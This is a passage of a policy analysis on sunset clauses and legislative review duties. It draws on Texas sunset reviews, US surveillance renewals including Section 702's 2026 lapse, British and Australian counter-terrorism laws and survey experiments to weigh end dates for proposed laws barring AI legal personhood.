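Texas has one of the best-known systems, which dates from 1977. State law sets a date on which an agency is abolished unless the Legislature passes a bill to continue it, typically for another 12 years, according to the Sunset Advisory Commission's *Report to the 89th Legislature* (2025).

The Knee Regulatory Research Center's *There Goes the Sun* describes the steps of a sunset review. The agency first writes an evaluation of itself. Staff of the Sunset Advisory Commission then do their own study of the agency's performance, its costs and whether the state needs it. The commission then holds public hearings and recommends that the Legislature continue, reform or abolish the agency. Changes that need legislation go into a "sunset bill". In 2023 the Legislature passed all 15 sunset bills, which covered 21 entities, according to the commission's *Compliance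 Report* (2025).

The Sunset Advisory Commission's *Impact of Sunset Reviews* counts 603 reviews since 1977. Texas has abolished 42 agencies and programs outright (7 percent of reviews) and another 54 while transferring their work or merging them with other bodies (9 percent). The remaining 507 reviews overstate how many agencies faced abolition and survived, because Texas reviews many agencies more than once and some cannot be abolished through sunset review. The Commission reports that nine of the 12 entities in the 2024–25 round were exempt from abolition.

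Even a real lapse may change less than expected. In 2025 the Legislature abolished the Texas Lottery Commission by declining to pass its sunset bill. The sunset review had found the commission too passive in important parts of its work. But the lottery continued, because the Legislature had arranged in advance, through a separate bill, to move it to the state's licensing department and order another review in 2028–29.

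Texas offers better evidence of reconsideration than Israel. The commission says that 80 percent of its recommendations to the Legislature since 2001 have become law, but this is its own measure of its success, and many recommendations concern management rather than whether the state should regulate something at all. Some reviews go further. One in 2018–19 led Texas to cut the number of alcohol licences and permits from 75 to 36. By then, the state had been running sunset reviews for four decades, but its alcohol laws had barely changed since 1935.

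The system also has critics who favour smaller government. The Texas Public Policy Foundation, a conservative advocacy group, argues that because sunset bills must pass, special interests use them to expand what agencies do. In Texas, others want to attach things to the renewal bill, whereas Congress attached the renewal of federal flood insurance to a budget that had to pass.

A state could not apply the Texas process unchanged to an exclusion law. No agency administers a ban on AI personhood, so nobody could write the self-evaluation, and there are no accounts or complaint records to inspect. The legislature would have to assign the review to someone. State auditors are not an obvious choice to judge theories of consciousness, though they would be better placed to study who pays when an AI system causes damage.

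### Why states gave up sunset review

Some states soon suspended or ended their sunset laws. South Dakota suspended its law in 1979, according to the Council of State Governments' *Summary of Sunset Legislation*, and Mississippi's ended in 1984. Wyoming's sunset process became program evaluation with no scheduled end dates. Another state stopped agencies from expiring automatically in 1992, so its legislature must now pass a bill to end one. Florida eliminated its sunset law in 2011.

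The usual explanation is that the reviews cost a lot and ended little. Baugus and Bose cite a doctoral thesis by Jonathan Waller, which found that states with sunset laws spent slightly less than others, but the difference was too small to rule out chance. Estimates for individual states are much more favourable. A Nevada study estimated that Texas saved $27 for every dollar it spent on reviews, and Minnesota $42. Such figures depend on assumptions about what each state would have spent without the reviews.

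Both findings could be correct if most of the savings came early, with the first reviews removing the agencies that were easiest to do without and later ones finding less to cut. The economist Ryan Quandt writes in a summary for the Archbridge Institute that agencies also learned how to survive a review and the process became routine. By the 1990s several states had repealed their laws or replaced them with performance audits, which carry no threat of expiry. Even in Texas, a senator who had served twice on the Sunset Advisory Commission proposed abolishing it because he thought it had outlived its usefulness.

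This argument is weaker for a human-primacy rule, because there is no backlog of exclusion laws to clear and the facts relevant to those laws are still changing. A second review, with ten more years of evidence about AI systems, could easily be more useful than the first. Reviews could still become routine, however.

### Sunset laws and economic growth

The most ambitious attempt to measure the effects of state sunset laws is *An iridescent sunset* (2025), by Tanner Jones and Quandt, in the *Journal of Regulatory Economics*. According to the Cicero Institute's *New Research*, Jones and Quandt used yearly state data from 1963 to 2022 and separated designs that earlier researchers had grouped together. Agency-based sunsets set end dates for agencies, rule-based sunsets set them for regulations, and in executive-led sunsets the executive branch takes the lead instead of the legislature.

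They relied on two techniques. Difference-in-differences compares the change in a state that adopts a law with the change over the same years in states that have not:

effect = (change in adopting states) − (change in comparison states)

If income per person rose by $5,000 in the first group and $3,000 in the second, the method's estimate of the law's effect would be $2,000. This is correct only if income would have risen equally in both groups without the law. The synthetic control method instead compares the adopting state with a weighted average of several other states that closely matched it before the law. Any later gap between the two is the estimated effect.

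Using the first technique, Jones and Quandt estimated that agency-based sunsets raised real economic output per person by 27 to 60 percent over time. Quandt's summary gives an average gain of about 27 percent, or $9,000, within ten years of adoption, with the gains tapering off after about five. Some groups of states had small or negative effects. When Jones and Quandt excluded states without a good match, the average fell meaningfully.

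The large estimates are hard to believe, and a smaller benefit is more plausible. A 27 percent gain over ten years means about 2.4 percentage points of extra growth every year, which would roughly double the American economy's normal growth per person. Outside Ohio, the reviews that Baugus and Bose counted ended only about one board or law in nine. Most states also adopted sunset laws within a few years of one another, which leaves few good comparisons and makes it easy to confuse the effects of the laws with the effects of other events in those states.

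Among rule-based sunsets, Tennessee's had the clearest result. Since 1991, new regulations there have expired within a year unless the legislature renews them. Output per person rose about $3,000 above that of the artificial comparison state, and the gap lasted through the end of the data. The estimates for New Hampshire and Utah were positive but inconclusive. Idaho's executive-led sunset was too recent to evaluate fully.

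Economic output cannot show whether legislators deliberated. Output could have risen whether Tennessee's legislature read every regulation closely or renewed nearly all of them in bulk while the deadline discouraged agencies from writing new ones. A legislature could also hold excellent hearings on an exclusion law and decide to narrow it without any visible change in the economic data.

Several of the organisations behind this research have a stake in the findings. Quandt is chief economist at the Cicero Institute, which campaigns on state policy and has promoted sunset laws in *Sunset and Cost Benefit Analysis Reforms in the State Regulatory Process* (2024). The Archbridge Institute published Quandt's recommendations for stricter sunset laws alongside the results, and the Mercatus Center generally favours lighter regulation. These interests do not make the findings wrong, and Jones and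 Quandt have made their data and code public. Baugus and Bose also report results, such as Waller's, that are awkward for supporters of sunset laws.

### Utah's AI office

At least one American AI law, Utah's 2024 AI Policy Act, has already reached an expiry date. The bill that extended the state's AI office to July 2027 is consistent with default renewal, although its text does not record what members discussed in committee. They had little evidence to discuss, because Utah's annual session ends in March and the act had been in force for less than a year when they voted. A company would barely have had time to join the testing program, let alone produce results. The extension gave lawmakers two more regular sessions, in 2026 and 2027, before the new deadline.

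The part of the act that lawmakers did rewrite that session, the consumer disclosure duties, had no end date. They probably rewrote it because businesses had to comply with the duties and had reasons to complain, whereas the office placed little burden on anyone. An exclusion law is more like the office, since few people would notice its effects in an ordinary year.

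## Surveillance and counter-terrorism powers that had to be renewed

Surveillance and counter-terrorism laws are a harder test of an end date than the Utah office, which lawmakers extended but few people would have missed. These laws restrict people's rights and have organised opponents who prepare for each deadline. Both laws that Rost names as models for an exclusion law are of this kind. Legislatures have renewed most such powers whenever they came due, and made many of them permanent. A few have lapsed, most recently in June 2026, when Congress failed to renew the law behind one of the US government's main intelligence programs.

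### The PATRIOT Act, 2001 to 2020

Congress passed the USA PATRIOT Act six weeks after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The act widened the government's powers to wiretap, search and collect records, and only one senator voted against it. Sixteen of its surveillance provisions were set to expire on 31 December 2005, and the rest of the act was permanent.

Senators blocked a compromise bill for the first renewal on 16 December 2005, the day the New York Times revealed that the National Security Agency (NSA) had been wiretapping without warrants. Congress then passed two short extensions. In March 2006 it made 14 of the 16 provisions permanent and set the other two to expire at the end of 2009. One allowed "roving" wiretaps, which follow a suspect from phone to phone. The other, Section 215, let the FBI obtain court orders for business records. Congress set the same expiry date for a power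 it had added in 2004, which allowed surveillance of a foreign "lone wolf" with no known link to a terrorist group.

The 2006 act also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit the FBI's use of Section 215 and of national security letters, which let the FBI demand records without a judge's approval. In March 2007 the inspector general reported widespread misuse of the letters. But the power to issue them had no end date, so Congress did not have to vote on renewing it.

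The next renewals look much more like default renewal. Congress extended the three remaining powers in a defence spending act in December 2009, then for a year, then for three months. In May 2011 it extended them unchanged for four more years. During the debate on that extension, Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat from Oregon, warned that Americans would be stunned to learn how the government was secretly interpreting the law. He couldn't explain why because the interpretation was classified, but the NSA was using Section 215 to collect records of Americans' phone calls in bulk.

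Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, disclosed the program in June 2013. In January 2014, a federal privacy board reported that it had found no terrorism investigation in which the program had made a concrete difference to the outcome. In May 2015, an appeals court ruled that Section 215 had never authorised the program. The three powers expired on 1 June 2015. The next day, Congress passed the USA FREEDOM Act, which restored them until December 2019 but ended the bulk collection. The House had approved the act by 338 votes to 88, and the Senate by 67 to 32.

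After another short extension, the powers expired again on 15 March 2020. The House and Senate passed different versions of a renewal, and President Trump threatened a veto. He was angry about the FBI's surveillance of Carter Page, a former adviser to his 2016 campaign. The FBI had carried out that surveillance under a permanent part of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act (FISA), not under any of the three expiring powers. House leaders cancelled a further vote, and Congress never restored the powers, although agents could keep using them in investigations that had begun before the lapse.

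### Section 702 before 2026

FISA ordinarily requires the government to persuade a judge that each target is probably a foreign power or its agent. Section 702 removes that step for foreigners outside the United States. A special court approves the government's procedures for up to a year, and the agencies then choose the targets and order American phone and internet companies to hand over their communications. The agencies also collect what Americans write or say to those targets. The law is controversial mainly because the FBI can search the results for Americans' communications without a warrant.

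According to the Congressional Research Service's *FISA Section 702 and the 2024 Reforming Intelligence and Securing America Act* (2025), the Section 702 surveillance program began with a 180-day law that Congress passed in August 2007 and that expired the following February. Congress enacted Section 702 in July 2008 and has included an end date in every renewal since. The Congressional Research Service adds that Congress has generally used these renewals to amend the program.

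In 2012 Congress extended Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act by five years without amending it. In January 2018, after the Snowden disclosures, it required the government to adopt rules for searching the data and limited some FBI searches. In 2024 it went further, writing more of the FBI's approval procedures into law, requiring yearly training, and banning the collection of messages that merely mention a target. An amendment to require a warrant for searches about Americans failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. Congress also renewed the program for only two years, so the warrant question would return quickly.

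The FBI reported 119,383 searches using Americans' details in 2022 and 7,413 in 2025, according to the anoni.net community's *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute* (2026). The number rose by about a third between 2024 and 2025. The 2024 act explains only part of the overall fall, because it wrote into law procedures that the FBI had already adopted. The FBI may have adopted them because a deadline was approaching, but the figures cannot show that.

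### The failed renewals of 2026

The two-year term did not lead to an early debate. In November 2025, with less than six months left, Marquis (2025) wrote in *Mum's the Word on FISA Section 702 Reauthorization* that hardly anyone in Washington was discussing the renewal. He thought the success of the 2024 reforms might help supporters win an extension without further changes. Instead, Congress spent the following spring voting on one proposal after another.

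| Date in 2026 | Proposal | Result |
|---|---|---|
| By 17 April | Five years, then 18 months | Both failed in the House |
| 17 April | Extension to 30 April | Passed |
| 29 April | Three years | Passed the House, 235–191; stalled in the Senate |
| 30 April | 45 days | Passed; House vote 261–111 |
| 5 June | Senate motion to advance an extension | Failed, 47–52 |
| 11 June | Extension to 2 July | Failed in the House, 198–218 |

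Republicans who wanted stronger privacy protections defeated the two long extensions in April, as Michigan Public (2026) reported. House leaders then assembled a majority for a three-year extension with some reforms, but added an unrelated ban on a central bank digital currency. The Senate preferred a 45-day extension without changes.

By early June, the parties seemed close to a deal on a three-year renewal with moderate reforms and no warrant requirement. Then Trump chose Bill Pulte, a housing official with no background in intelligence, as acting director of national intelligence. Democrats refused to renew the law while he had the job. Michigan Public's *A key U.S. spy tool has lapsed* (2026) reports that the talks broke down at this point. PBS's *Senate blocks extending key surveillance program following backlash over Trump pick* (2026) reports that some Republicans joined Democrats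 in blocking an extension in the Senate on 5 June.

The House bill of 11 June needed two-thirds of the votes because leaders had brought it up under an expedited procedure, and it fell 80 short. According to the Washington Examiner's *House votes down FISA patch, risking first-ever lapse in key spy power* (2026), 19 Republicans voted against it. Some wanted a warrant requirement, and others wanted the Senate to take up the three-year bill. Even if all 19 had switched, the bill would have had 217 votes, enough for a simple majority but well below the 278 it needed. Members then left for a recess, and Section 702 expired at the end of the next day.

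### What continued after the lapse

Surveillance continued because a transition clause in the 2008 act keeps any order or directive already in force valid until its own expiry date. The Brennan Center, a legal institute that favours a warrant requirement, says the court approved the latest yearly certifications on 17 March 2026, so collection can go on until March 2027.

Before the lapse, some lawmakers worried that companies would stop cooperating. A company that refuses risks a fine of $250,000 a day. The Congressional Research Service's *The Impact of FISA Section 702's Repeal* (2026) also describes a precedent. When the 180-day law expired in 2008, a company disputed an order issued before the expiry, and the surveillance court held that the order still bound it. That law's transition clause had similar wording.

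Once the current certifications expire, the government will generally need a separate court order for each target, with evidence that the target is an agent of a foreign power. The program had an estimated 349,823 targets in 2025. Getting that many individual orders is hardly practical, so March 2027 is a more serious deadline than June 2026 was.

The delay changed how Congress behaved. In June, House Speaker Mike Johnson had warned of a possible calamity. By mid-July, Roll Call's *Where has all the FISA fire gone?* (2026) reported that lawmakers were in no rush to act, and suggested that the continuing collection was part of the reason. A transition clause protects people from a sudden change when legislators miss a deadline, but it also gives legislators less reason to meet the deadline. If a ban on superintelligence had such a clause, a missed vote would not free companies to start building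 immediately, but the ban's supporters would find it harder to persuade colleagues that renewal was urgent.

Section 702 was still lapsed on 4 December 2026, according to *The restoration of FISA Section 702 and the warrant dispute*. In November the attorney general and the heads of two intelligence offices asked Congress to restore it. Supporters hoped to restore it before January, when the Democrats take control of both chambers. Baratta (2026), in *Intelligence Hawks Plot to Sneak Through Warrantless Spying*, reports a Republican senator's plan to attach the renewal to the annual defence bill. On 12 November, a coalition of 27 groups objected to that plan in a letter announced in Demand Progress' *Privacy Advocates to Congress* (2026). The defence bill itself had only narrowly passed the House in July, by 216 votes to 212.

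### Two explanations for the lapse

Privacy campaigners welcomed the lapse, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, in *Victory! 702 has Expired!* (McKinney, 2026). There is a good case that the end date did what its designers intended. Supporters of the program had to find votes for it, and opponents could keep refusing offers while they held out for a warrant requirement. Representative Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee and a supporter of the program, urged colleagues to act before January because he expected "a very different 702" to emerge from the next Congress. Wyden told Sledge (2026), in *Establishment Dems Want to Renew Trump’s Domestic Spy Powers Before New Congress*, that he had never felt so close to real reform.

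But Congress has not passed any reform yet. The lapse has improved the opponents' bargaining position, though Congress may still end it by renewing the powers unchanged in the defence bill.

Bargaining over the SAVE America Act, a bill that would require people to prove their citizenship when they register to vote, helps to explain why the lapse of Section 702 has continued, but it is a poor explanation of why the lapse began. Techdirt's *FISA 702 Surveillance Authority Expires* (2026) blames the voting bill in its headline, and some conservative Republicans did try to link the bill to Section 702's renewal in March (Baratta, 2026). But Axios' *Trump ties FISA renewal to his stalled voting bill* (2026) dates Trump's demand to Sunday 14 June, two days after the lapse, and before the deadline he had been asking Congress for a short extension. On 17 June he repeated that he would not approve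 one bill without the other.

Pulte's appointment explains that better. On 29 April, 42 House Democrats voted for the three-year renewal and 22 Republicans voted against it. On 11 June, seven Democrats voted for the three-week extension and 19 Republicans voted against it. Republican opposition hardly changed, but most of the Democratic support was gone. The comparison is rough because the bills were different, but Axios' *House rejects last-ditch FISA extension ahead of Friday deadline* (2026) also reports that Republicans had been close to a bipartisan coalition before Trump picked Pulte.

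The Senate Republican Leader's *From Record-Breaking Shutdowns to Blocking FISA and the NDAA* dismissed Pulte's appointment as an excuse. Democrats replied that Pulte had shown he was willing to search government databases for damaging material on Trump's opponents. If so, his appointment was relevant to whether Congress should renew a power to search private messages, but it was not evidence of how well the program worked or whether a warrant requirement would harm it.

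The lapse probably required both the end date and Pulte's appointment. If Section 702 had been permanent, it would have remained in force however much Democrats protested about Pulte. If Trump had chosen someone else, Congress would probably have renewed it without the warrant requirement. The lapse is good evidence that an end date gives a minority real power at a moment of distrust, but weak evidence that an end date makes legislators study a law.

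### Britain and Australia

Britain's Parliament passed the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act almost without dissent in November 1974, eight days after bombs in two Birmingham pubs killed 21 people. The Act let police hold suspects for up to seven days without charge and let ministers bar people, including British citizens from Northern Ireland, from entering Great Britain. These powers would expire after six months unless Parliament renewed them.

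Parliament renewed the powers in the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act 1974, and passed replacement acts in 1976, 1984 and 1989. Renewals were annual from 1976. The Labour Party voted against them for much of the 1980s and early 1990s, but governments with a majority never lost a renewal vote. In 1983 an official review by Lord Jellicoe recommended removing the words "Temporary Provisions" from the title because the act was clearly not temporary. The Terrorism Act 2000 made most of the scheme permanent.

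In March 1998, a few weeks before the Good Friday Agreement on Northern Ireland, Parliament let one important power lapse, the power to exclude people, and renewed the rest of the act. The Labour government that had taken office the year before could have repealed the power without waiting for a renewal date, but the annual vote meant it only had to leave the power out of the renewal.

Australia's control orders have a shorter but similar history. A control order lets a court restrict where a person goes and whom they meet, without convicting them of a crime. Parliament created the orders in December 2005 with a ten-year limit, and courts issued only two in the first eight years. In 2012 the government's independent monitor of security laws, Bret Walker, recommended abolishing them in their existing form. Parliament instead widened them in 2014, when Australians were travelling to fight for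 Islamic State, and moved the end date to September 2018. Later acts moved it to September 2021, December 2022, December 2023 and, in 2023, to 7 December 2026. Both main parties supported the scheme throughout.

Australia had the kind of independent review that many critics of sunset clauses say is missing. Walker reported well before the deadline and gave a clear answer, but a new threat mattered more to legislators than the report. Legislators could likewise give less weight to an expert assessment of AI consciousness if it appeared soon after an AI system had caused a serious accident.

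### Whether the end dates caused the changes

The political scientist John Finn, in *Sunset Clauses and Democratic Deliberation* (2010), and the legal scholar John Ip, in *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (2013), examined how sunset clauses on anti-terrorism laws had worked in practice. They found that a renewal date did not reliably produce serious debate or good evidence, and that when these laws changed, it was usually because of outside events.

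It would be hard to find a case in this history where legislators changed their minds simply because a review was due. Congress renewed Section 215 in 2011, when most of the public, and probably many members, did not know what it allowed. The big change came in 2015, after a leak and a court ruling. In 2020 and 2026 the trigger was a dispute over something other than the expiring power. Britain dropped its exclusion power under a new government during peace negotiations.

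Finn and Ip's conclusion leaves open how an outside event leads to a change in the law. The fairest test is to look at similar events involving laws with no end date, such as the law on national security letters. The inspector general reported serious misuse of the letters in 2007, but Congress did not substantially change the law until 2015. It made the change in the USA FREEDOM Act, the bill it had to pass to restore the three temporary powers that had expired.

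The history of that bill also suggests that the sunset mattered. The House passed an earlier version in May 2014, more than a year before the deadline, so the Snowden disclosures could lead legislators to act without an end date. But the Senate blocked it that November, when 58 senators voted to proceed and 60 were needed, and the reform became law only after the powers had run out. In March 2014 President Obama had also proposed ending the bulk collection, and the court ruling might eventually have forced a change. A stronger test would require a country that had the same leak and no sunset, and there isn't one.

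The best reply to Finn and Ip is therefore that outside events could influence the law because the end date forced a vote on it. People who already had a reason to change the law could use that vote, and their opponents could not avoid it. Where nobody had such a reason, as in most of the British renewals, the vote changed very little.

This is a less hopeful case for an end date than the one Rost makes, but it fits an exclusion law reasonably well. The outside event might be a scientific finding about AI systems, or a court case in which the bar on personhood left an injured person without compensation. The renewal vote would be well timed if the event happened in the ninth year of a ten-year law, but if it happened in the second, campaigners would have to keep attention on it for eight years or persuade the legislature to act early, as they would with a permanent law. Surveillance has attracted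 permanent organisations able to wait that long, and 27 of them signed the November letter. The exclusion bills have few such opponents, so an event that ought to change one of these laws could pass with nobody ready to campaign on it.

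## Experiments on how people judge temporary rules

Experiments can isolate how much an end date affects people's judgement of a rule. Researchers describe the same rule to everyone, vary its end date or history at random, and compare the answers. Real renewals can't isolate this effect, because legislators were also reacting to attacks, leaks and appointments. Two teams have run such experiments, one in Israel and one in the United States.

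### Interrogation powers in Israel

*The slippery slope of rights-restricting temporary measures* (Motsenok, Steiner and colleagues, 2020) reports three online experiments run with Jewish Israelis in the second half of 2016. Respondents read a proposal to let the Israel Security Agency use physical means when interrogating Jewish citizens in terrorism cases and said whether they would approve it.

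The first experiment had 1,206 respondents and 20 versions of the proposal, which differed in how long the power would last and how long it had already been in force. Approval was 59.2 percent when the power was new and 74.8 percent when it was already in force. The length of time in force made no clear difference, with approval at 72.8 percent after six months and 75.8 percent after five years.

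Motsenok and colleagues attribute the gap to status quo bias, the tendency to prefer the present state of affairs because it is the present one. They also offer a more rational explanation. Respondents knew nothing about the power's results, and some may have assumed that the government would not propose extending a power that had failed. If so, five years of use should have reassured respondents more than six months did, but it was barely more reassuring.

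This part of the experiment compares an existing power with a new one. It doesn't show that an end date helps a rule survive, because a permanent rule would also benefit from already being in force.

When respondents saw only one version of a new power, an end date had little effect on approval. About 60 percent approved a temporary version and 55 percent a permanent one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This was a weak test because only about 60 people judged the permanent version. The second experiment, with 402 respondents, was a better test. In it, 53.3 percent approved a six-month power and 52.6 percent approved the same power with no time limit.

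The researchers then asked the second group whether they would approve the power for six months. Of the 91 who had refused the open-ended version, 11.2 percent now said yes. In the first experiment, 11.3 percent of those who had refused one version accepted a shorter one. The shift is 11 percent of the opponents, or about 5 percent of everyone asked, though Motsenok and colleagues describe it as 11 percent of votes. A shift of this size could still decide a close vote. In the imaginary chamber of 100 members, the rule's supporters would gain the six votes they need if one in nine of the other 55 accepted a temporary version.

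The shorter term also put some people off. Only 43.2 percent of the second group approved the six-month power, so more than a quarter of those who had accepted the open-ended version rejected the temporary one. They may have thought six months was too short to be useful. But legislators who wanted a permanent law would probably accept a temporary one rather than nothing.

In the third experiment, 395 people chose from a list that included rejection, three temporary versions and a permanent one. The table compares their answers with those of the people in the second experiment who first considered the open-ended power by itself.

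| | Open-ended power offered alone | All versions offered together |
|---|---|---|
| Reject | 47.4% | 38.7% |
| Approve temporarily | Not offered | 43.8% |
| Approve permanently | 52.6% | 17.5% |

Motsenok and colleagues attribute the popularity of the temporary versions to the compromise effect, the tendency to choose an option because it lies between two extremes. Respondents seem to have paid more attention to an option's place on the list than to its length. When the shortest option was one year, 32.5 percent chose it. When the list also included six months, only 12.6 percent chose one year. If people judge exclusion laws in the same way, a ten-year term would be more popular as the shortest option than if a five-year term were also offered.

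The table also suggests that an end date can reduce a restriction. Approval of the permanent power was about 35 points lower when temporary versions were available, while rejection was only about 9 points lower. So most of the people who chose a temporary version would probably have accepted a permanent one. The comparison is rough because the two columns come from different groups of people and three of the five answer options in the third experiment were temporary.

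### Health laws in the United States

Underhill and Ayres (2022), in *Sunsets Are for Suckers*, tested whether a sunset clause makes people more likely to support a law whose politics they dislike. In autumn 2019 they recruited 1,639 American adults through Amazon's MTurk, a website that pays people to do small online tasks. Each participant read about one bill that aimed either to reduce drug overdose deaths or to improve the health of people on Medicaid, the public insurance program for people with low incomes or disabilities.

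The bills, on drug policy and Medicaid, came in liberal, neutral and conservative versions. The liberal ones would have legalised supervised sites for drug use or extended Medicaid to more people. The conservative ones would have increased penalties for drug possession or required many Medicaid recipients to work or volunteer. Each bill either had no sunset clause, expired after five years unless Congress renewed it, or expired after five years unless the federal health department certified that it had worked. About 91 people read each of the 18 combinations.

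Overall, the sunset clauses made no difference to average support, which was between 4.6 and 4.7 on a seven-point scale under all three endings. Differences appeared when Underhill and Ayres divided the participants by their politics.

| Average support, from 1 to 7 | No sunset | Plain sunset | Sunset tied to evaluation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals judging conservative laws | 2.70 | 3.25 | 3.33 |
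| Conservatives judging liberal laws | 3.92 | 3.74 | 3.84 |
| Liberals judging liberal laws | 5.24 | 4.92 | 5.19 |
| Conservatives judging conservative laws | 4.48 | 4.88 | 5.08 |

Liberals were less hostile to conservative laws that had a sunset clause, though on average they still opposed those laws. Sunset clauses did not make conservatives less hostile to liberal laws. Underhill and Ayres call this a "sucker" effect because only one side compromises, and they warn that frequent use of sunset clauses could gradually make legislation more conservative.

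That conclusion needs more evidence. Underhill and Ayres had not predicted the asymmetry, and they acknowledge that the study was too small for reliable comparisons within political groups. In the published averages, the two sides' responses differed by about 0.7 points, with a margin of error of nearly a full point, so the difference could be due to chance.

If the asymmetry is real, it may be because conservatives had less faith in the sunset clause. Compared with liberals, they thought Congress was more likely to keep a law with a sunset clause even if the law failed. Legislatures have often extended temporary laws, so the conservatives' expectation may have been more accurate.

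The kind of law may also matter more than the politics of the person judging it. Both conservative laws placed new burdens on people, while both liberal laws gave people more freedom or benefits. Conservatives also rated conservative laws higher when the laws had a sunset clause, although that result was statistically weaker. A sunset clause might therefore make restrictions in particular more acceptable, and an exclusion law is a restriction whichever party sponsors it. The experiment included no liberal restrictions, so it can't separate this explanation from the political one.

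Sunset clauses tied to an evaluation did not clearly get more support than those with only an expiry date. But nearly all the bills, including those without a sunset clause, included a study of the law's effects, so the experiment tested whether people want a law's survival to depend on a study, not whether they want a study at all.

Votes on real bills suggest a larger effect. Underhill and Ayres cite Frank Fagan and Firat Bilgel's analysis of 1,025 bills from the 2007–2009 Congress, in which 13 percent of bills with a time limit became law, compared with 5 percent of permanent ones. As with the Israeli government bills, some of this gap may reflect the kinds of bill that get an end date.

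### The sunset paradox

In *The Paradox of Counterterrorism Sunset Provisions* (2013), the legal scholar Emily Berman argues that sunset clauses can worsen the problem they are meant to solve. Legislators who worry that a security law is excessive insist on an end date, which makes the law easier to pass. If the end date then fails to correct the law, they have helped to entrench it. This argument has become known as the sunset paradox. Berman concludes that people who care about civil liberties should stop treating sunsets as an effective safeguard.

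Whether a sunset clause backfires depends on how much it helps a bill to pass and how likely the legislature is to renew the law. Over 30 years, a law with a ten-year term can be expected to be in force for

10 × p × (1 + r + r²) years

where p is the chance that the bill passes and r is the chance that the legislature renews the law at each deadline. If nobody ever repeals it, a permanent law can be expected to be in force for 30 × p years.

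Suppose a permanent bill has a 50 percent chance of passing, for an expected 15 years in force, and adding a sunset clause raises that chance to 60 percent. If each renewal is 90 percent likely, the expected time in force rises to about 16.3 years, so the clause backfires. If each renewal is 70 percent likely, the expected time falls to about 13.1 years. The two versions break even when each renewal is about 82 percent likely.

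Lauenroth (2025), in *The Critical Nature of Sunset Provisions in National Security Legislation*, objects that Berman has mistaken a correlation for a cause. Lauenroth argues that Congress overreacts to attacks whether or not its laws have an end date, and sometimes adds one because it suspects it is overreacting. Lauenroth points to the 2001 and 2002 authorisations to use military force, which had no end date and also proved badly flawed. Those examples show that Congress can overreach without a sunset clause, but a clause could still help some excessive laws pass.

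The Israeli experiments are better evidence on that point, because people were randomly assigned the version they saw. The results partly support Berman. An end date won no extra approval when people saw only one version, but it persuaded some opponents when it was offered as a concession, which is how a sunset clause usually enters a bill.

Her other premise, that sunsets don't lead legislators to correct laws later, is too strong as a general rule. Just Security's *Sunsets Need Sunshine* argues that Congress would not have passed the USA FREEDOM Act without both the sunset and Snowden's disclosures.

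The paradox applies to an exclusion law only if a sunset clause wins votes that the bill needs and later legislatures renew the law almost automatically. Often the bill doesn't need those votes. Four states have enacted such laws without an end date, and Oklahoma's House passed its bill overwhelmingly. If a permanent bill has a 98 percent chance of passing, a sunset clause can increase the law's expected time in force only if it makes passage virtually certain and each renewal is more than about 98 percent likely. In such a state, an end date is much more likely to shorten the ban than to prolong it.

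The four laws have already been enacted, so adding an end date could not make them easier to pass. The paradox is a greater risk where a bill has stalled, as in Ohio, but only if doubts about permanence are holding it up. If a committee chair has no time for the bill, an end date may not help.

The renewal condition is harder to judge, because the Israeli respondents had to give an answer, whereas a legislature can let a law lapse without voting. If legislators do vote on an existing ban on AI personhood, status quo bias might make them favour it.

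People who think AI systems should never have legal personhood would see no paradox here, because they would have the ban they wanted if a sunset clause helped it pass and legislators then kept renewing it.

Motsenok and colleagues suggest weakening status quo bias by requiring a larger majority for an extension, or by making legislators repeat the whole legislative process. A larger majority might not be enough, because in their first experiment support for the existing power would have met a two-thirds requirement, although support for the new power would not.

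### How far the results apply

Neither team tested legislators, who know more about how renewals work and have to think about parties and elections. Status quo bias probably affects them too. Sheffer, Loewen and colleagues gave decision tasks to serving politicians in Belgium, Canada and Israel for *Nonrepresentative Representatives* (2017). The politicians stuck to policies described as the status quo more than other people did, and were more inclined to persist with a course of action they had already invested in. No comparable evidence shows that politicians see a sunset clause as a compromise.

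Public opinion can also influence politicians who would reason differently on their own. *Who's Afraid of Policy Experiments?* (Dur, Non and colleagues, 2023) found that Dutch voters strongly supported randomised trials of policies, especially when they had no firm view of the policy. Dutch politicians adjusted their stated opinions of such trials to match what they were told voters thought. A trial is different from a sunset clause, but many people probably have no firm view on AI personhood either, and they might welcome a provisional rule.

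Neither experiment appears to have been directly replicated. Underhill and Ayres suggested repeating theirs with state legislators, but nobody seems to have done so. The closest later work is a group of surveys about using phones to track the spread of COVID-19. For *Public acceptance of privacy-encroaching policies to address the COVID-19 pandemic*, researchers in the United Kingdom asked people who had found tracking unacceptable whether a sunset clause would change their minds, and some said it would.

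Surveys elsewhere found similar increases. In *The acceptability and uptake of smartphone tracking for COVID-19 in Australia*, 62 to 70 percent of people accepted tracking at first, and acceptance of one version reached 87 percent with a sunset clause and other privacy options. In *High Acceptance of COVID-19 Tracing Technologies in Taiwan*, acceptance started at 67 to 73 percent and also rose when the conditions included deleting the data after six months.

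These surveys support the finding that an end date wins over some opponents, but they probably exaggerate its effect. The British researchers asked only opponents about a sunset clause, so the answers could only increase support. The second Israeli experiment also included supporters, and more of them withdrew their support than opponents were won over. Some opponents may also agree just because someone asked them again. To measure that, researchers would need a comparison group that heard the same proposal twice.

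Physical interrogation and health policy also differ greatly from the legal status of AI. Someone who thinks it wrong to hurt a prisoner will think it wrong on the first day, so a six-month limit barely addresses their objection. Many critics of exclusion laws, by contrast, worry that a ban will stay in force after the facts that justified it have changed. A ten-year limit addresses that worry more directly, so it might persuade more than one opponent in nine.

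## Review duties that leave the law in force

Legislators who fear that a ban will outlast the facts behind it, but don't want it to expire automatically, can require a review instead of setting an end date. The law stays in force even if nobody carries out the review. Britain, Canada and the European Union have used review clauses for years. Reviewers there often miss their deadlines, and there is little evidence that their reports often change the law.

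### How a review clause works

Canada's Conflict of Interest Act, which sets ethics rules for ministers and other federal office-holders, has a typical review clause. The clause, reproduced in the Canadian Bar Association's *Statutory Review of the Conflict of Interest Act* (2013), required a parliamentary committee to begin a "comprehensive review" of the act within five years. The committee then had a year, or longer with Parliament's permission, to report back and recommend changes. The clause did not require Parliament to debate or vote on the report.

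The clause also left open which committee would do the work. The House of Commons did not choose one until December 2012, five months after the deadline, and the committee had no power to start before then.

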